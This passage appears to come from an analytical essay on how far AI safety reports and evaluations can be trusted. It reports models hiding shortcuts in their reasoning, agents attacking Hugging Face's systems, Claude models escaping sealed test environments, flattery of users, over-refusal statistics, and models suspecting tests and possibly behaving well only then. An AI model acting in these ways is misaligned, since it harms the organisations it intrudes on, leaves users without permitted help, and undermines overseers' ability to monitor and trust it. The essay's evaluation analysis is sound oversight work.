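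The evidence on finding new weaknesses was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already searched.

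Epoch's review relied partly on Anthropic's numbers, since one of its benchmarks was Anthropic's own and Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview's perfect score on it. But the British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found a step up over earlier models, as reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic was therefore right about the gain in exploiting weaknesses but may have overstated the gain in finding them. A reader who dismissed the whole announcement as hype would have been wrong about the first claim, which had better support.

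### Bad news in companies' own reports

The three largest American developers have all recently published results that make them look bad. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

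In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the existing safeguards failed. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the real systems of outside organisations.

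A finding against a company's interest deserves extra credence only if the company could have kept it quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic could not count on that, because the organisations whose systems the agents entered might have discovered the intrusions and announced them. A company that expects the news to come out anyway loses little by publishing it. Google's report of its training accident has a better claim to extra credence, since probably nobody outside the company would have learned of the accident. But Google also used the episode to defend its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. A reader can accept the figures and still question whether they justify the policy.

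Damaging facts in a report don't make the reassuring ones beside them more credible, as the Supreme Court held for confessions in *Williamson*. OpenAI's report describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal prototype that was not intended for release. That is accurate, but METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the same incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the prototype. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, although OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

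Disclosing some problems is also weaker evidence that a safety report is complete when readers expect such disclosures. Suppose readers expect about three admitted problems and would distrust a report with none. A company that found ten problems then publishes the mildest three, the same number as a company that found only three and published them all. Readers learn that the published problems are real, but almost nothing about how many others there are.

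### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on the same day in August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so the other could test what the models themselves would do.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of a joint exercise with OpenAI. Anthropic ran the same tests on four OpenAI models and two of its own. In the largest test, one copy of Claude held long simulated conversations with each model, often posing as a user with a harmful or bizarre request, and another copy scored the answers, usually without being able to see whose model it was judging. Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better,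 though it refused harmless requests more often. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or encourage their mistaken beliefs.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models did as well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better, at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. The OpenAI models refused less often but made up more answers.

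A rival's favourable findings deserve the most weight, so Anthropic's favourable opinion of o3 is probably the most informative result from the exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. OpenAI's praise for Claude deserves somewhat less weight than it seems to, because one of OpenAI's tests reused prompts that had worked against its own models, and Claude had different weak spots. Anthropic's fictional scenarios were slanted against Claude, because its staff had designed them around Claude's known faults.

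Further choices put the other company's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic's main test had models operate software tools through a text format that its staff had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the format in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also had no way to preserve the OpenAI models' private reasoning from one turn to the next. Such disadvantages could arise without either company intending them, because each used the tools it already had. Both companies warned against exact comparisons.

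The two companies were also less opposed than ordinary rivals. They exchanged results before publication, and each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. Both gain if the public thinks AI is under control, so Bowman and colleagues' conclusion that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned" deserves less weight than the comparison that Anthropic lost.

Joint safety testing between OpenAI and Anthropic has not become routine. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the exercise, alleging a breach of its terms of service (iAfrica, *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*). In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the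 talks as still under way, but two days later *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had lapsed after reaching the contract stage.

The proposed terms would have limited what the tests could show. They covered only commercial models, which would have excluded the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Neither company could have kept the data from its tests, so a tester would have had no records to support its findings if the other company disputed them.

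### The dispute over outside evaluators

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence".

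Reuters reported in October that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as the 5th, according to two unnamed people who knew about the talks. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

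Both companies objected to this account, but their replies confirm part of it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but that it does redact confidential information and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with. Reuters had also seen a contract that lets a company stop evaluators from publishing confidential information.

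Such clauses are common in the technology business, but the details a company regards as trade secrets, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. A right of approval goes further, because it lets the company block a report for any reason. In drug trials, that kind of control over publication was associated with more favourable results.

The evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. They want control over their findings, broad access, protection from retaliation, and a rule that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture wouldn't meet that last condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The evaluators also have an interest here, since the rule would exclude large consulting firms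 that compete with them for the work. The rule is still sensible, because an evaluator with a valuable side business has more to lose from an unwelcome report than its fee.

In late September, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it did not specify how the reviews should work. A company could keep the promise by hiring a firm of its choice and approving the firm's report before publication. A company's signature is therefore little reason to trust its evaluations more.

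OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That makes it closer to a consultant than an auditor, though the announcement describes all four as independent assessors.

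### How a company can influence an unpaid evaluator

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented example of an access-dependent evaluation. OpenAI didn't pay for it, but the investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. They estimate that this use was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI had far more influence over the scope. It set the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. Earlier incidents during training were also excluded. The report therefore can't serve as a verdict on OpenAI's safety, which the investigators weren't allowed to study.

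Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI for the data. During their first two visits they worked with about 285 records of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them about 1,200 records chosen by a broader search, and the work took six days instead of the planned two. They write that they substantially revised the report as a result. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the records of the agents that had sent them. This check, of a kind that readers of a drug trial can rarely make, convinced them that they had records from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

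Even so, the investigators had far too much material to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. OpenAI had built that model, and copies of it had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the agents' view of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, though the private version had more than 100. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

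In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work by Whittaker on the same pressure, which researchers who rely on a company's resources can feel even when no one censors them.

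The investigators challenged the data they were given, obtained more, and published many facts that embarrassed OpenAI. They also had no obvious reason to invent the footnote, which weakens their own report. OpenAI could redact the report and withdraw access, but a commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, went too far in arguing that this meant nobody could call it independent "in any sense". Readers can put considerable trust in the report's specific findings while being warier of its tone and its praise for OpenAI's cooperation, which pressure to stay on good terms would affect most.

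OpenAI later chose METR for further work, and METR is now investigating Anthropic's incident, so METR evidently didn't lose access because of the report. Companies may tolerate criticism, or METR may have judged correctly how much they would tolerate. One report isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Evaluators that companies fund but don't choose

Several American laws and bills would create independent verification organisations, which governments license to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws and bills.

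| Law or bill | Who qualifies as an evaluator | Must developers be evaluated? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Organisations that a state agency designates | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Qualified professionals | Yes, every year from 2028, if they are large |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Organisations with a state licence | No |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed, federal) | Organisations licensed through the Commerce Department | Yes, every six months, if they are large |

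Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the Ohio bill would also require evaluators to be independent of the AI industry. But if a company can pick any licensed evaluator, it can pick a lenient one. Suppose five licensed evaluators would catch a serious fault in 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of unsafe models. If they were assigned at random, they would catch 70% of the faults on average. If companies always chose the most lenient one, only 50% would be caught, even though every evaluator was honest. Strict evaluators would also lose business, so over time there might be fewer of them.

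Kalkar and colleagues therefore want to separate who pays from who evaluates. In their design, a fund collects the money and a separate process selects and pays qualified evaluators. This resembles the common funds that pay for some drug and pollution research. Several of them work for AI evaluation organisations, which would probably gain from guaranteed funding, but the argument about lenient evaluators doesn't depend on trusting the proposers.

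Other proposals deal with only part of the problem. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would remove the fee but leave the company in control of access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends safe harbours, which legally protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. These would help people who test public models and fear losing their accounts or being sued, but wouldn't give them a company's internal records.

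A common fund would not provide those records either. Even if a separate body appointed the evaluator, the company could still be slow to answer questions or leave out files. For the arrangement to work, the law would have to give evaluators a right to the data as well as a fee, much as drug regulators can demand trial results. It would also need enough competent evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues describe both the profession and its methods as immature.

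### Which drug-trial safeguards carry over

Drug companies have to register trials before starting them. An AI company could do the same for the tests it relies on to justify a release, by recording the exact version of the model, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. But it couldn't publish the questions, because developers might train their models on them. Forum AI, which evaluates other companies' systems and sells no rival model, partly solves this problem by fixing its core test questions before each run and keeping them secret, according to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). A company could deposit its questions with a verification body, which could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

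Registration would still be easier to evade for AI tests than for drug trials. A large drug trial takes years, costs millions and involves many hospitals, so a company can hardly run one in secret before deciding whether to register it. An AI company can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it only if the model passes. Requiring companies to report every run would address this better, particularly if their computers logged tests automatically. Because companies test models constantly during training, the rule would need to focus on the versions they release or use internally, and include failed attempts at the same test.

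Evaluators could check such a log by sampling, as METR and Redwood did with the agents' messages. If they picked 100 test runs at random from the company's computing records and found all of them in the log, they could be about 95% confident that no more than 3% were missing.

Of the safeguards used in clinical trials, access to the raw data is probably the easiest to apply to AI tests, because these tests leave complete written records. A reviewer can reread and rescore every answer, whereas nobody can re-examine a patient from a trial that ended ten years ago. Some records would have to stay confidential because they might contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but reviewers could read them on the company's premises.

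The speed of development is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview nine weeks after announcing it. A yearly audit could easily miss the entire time a model is the company's best. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined, and that evaluators should reassess the system when it changes. This is right in principle, but it means evidence about AI safety goes out of date much faster than evidence about a pill, whose ingredients stay the same.

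Unlike drugs, AI models can also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic itself said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from that December, described a test in which a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in a safety evaluation in 96% of cases.

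A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. In the worst case, though, it always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. In 1,000 test scenarios that it never suspected, evaluators would almost certainly see it misbehave at least once. If it suspected 96% of them, only 40 scenarios would be informative, and the chance of seeing any misbehaviour would fall to about 33%. Registering the test and publishing every run wouldn't help, because even an accurately reported test would have little power to detect the fault. Evaluators would need more realistic tests, or records of what the model does in ordinary use.
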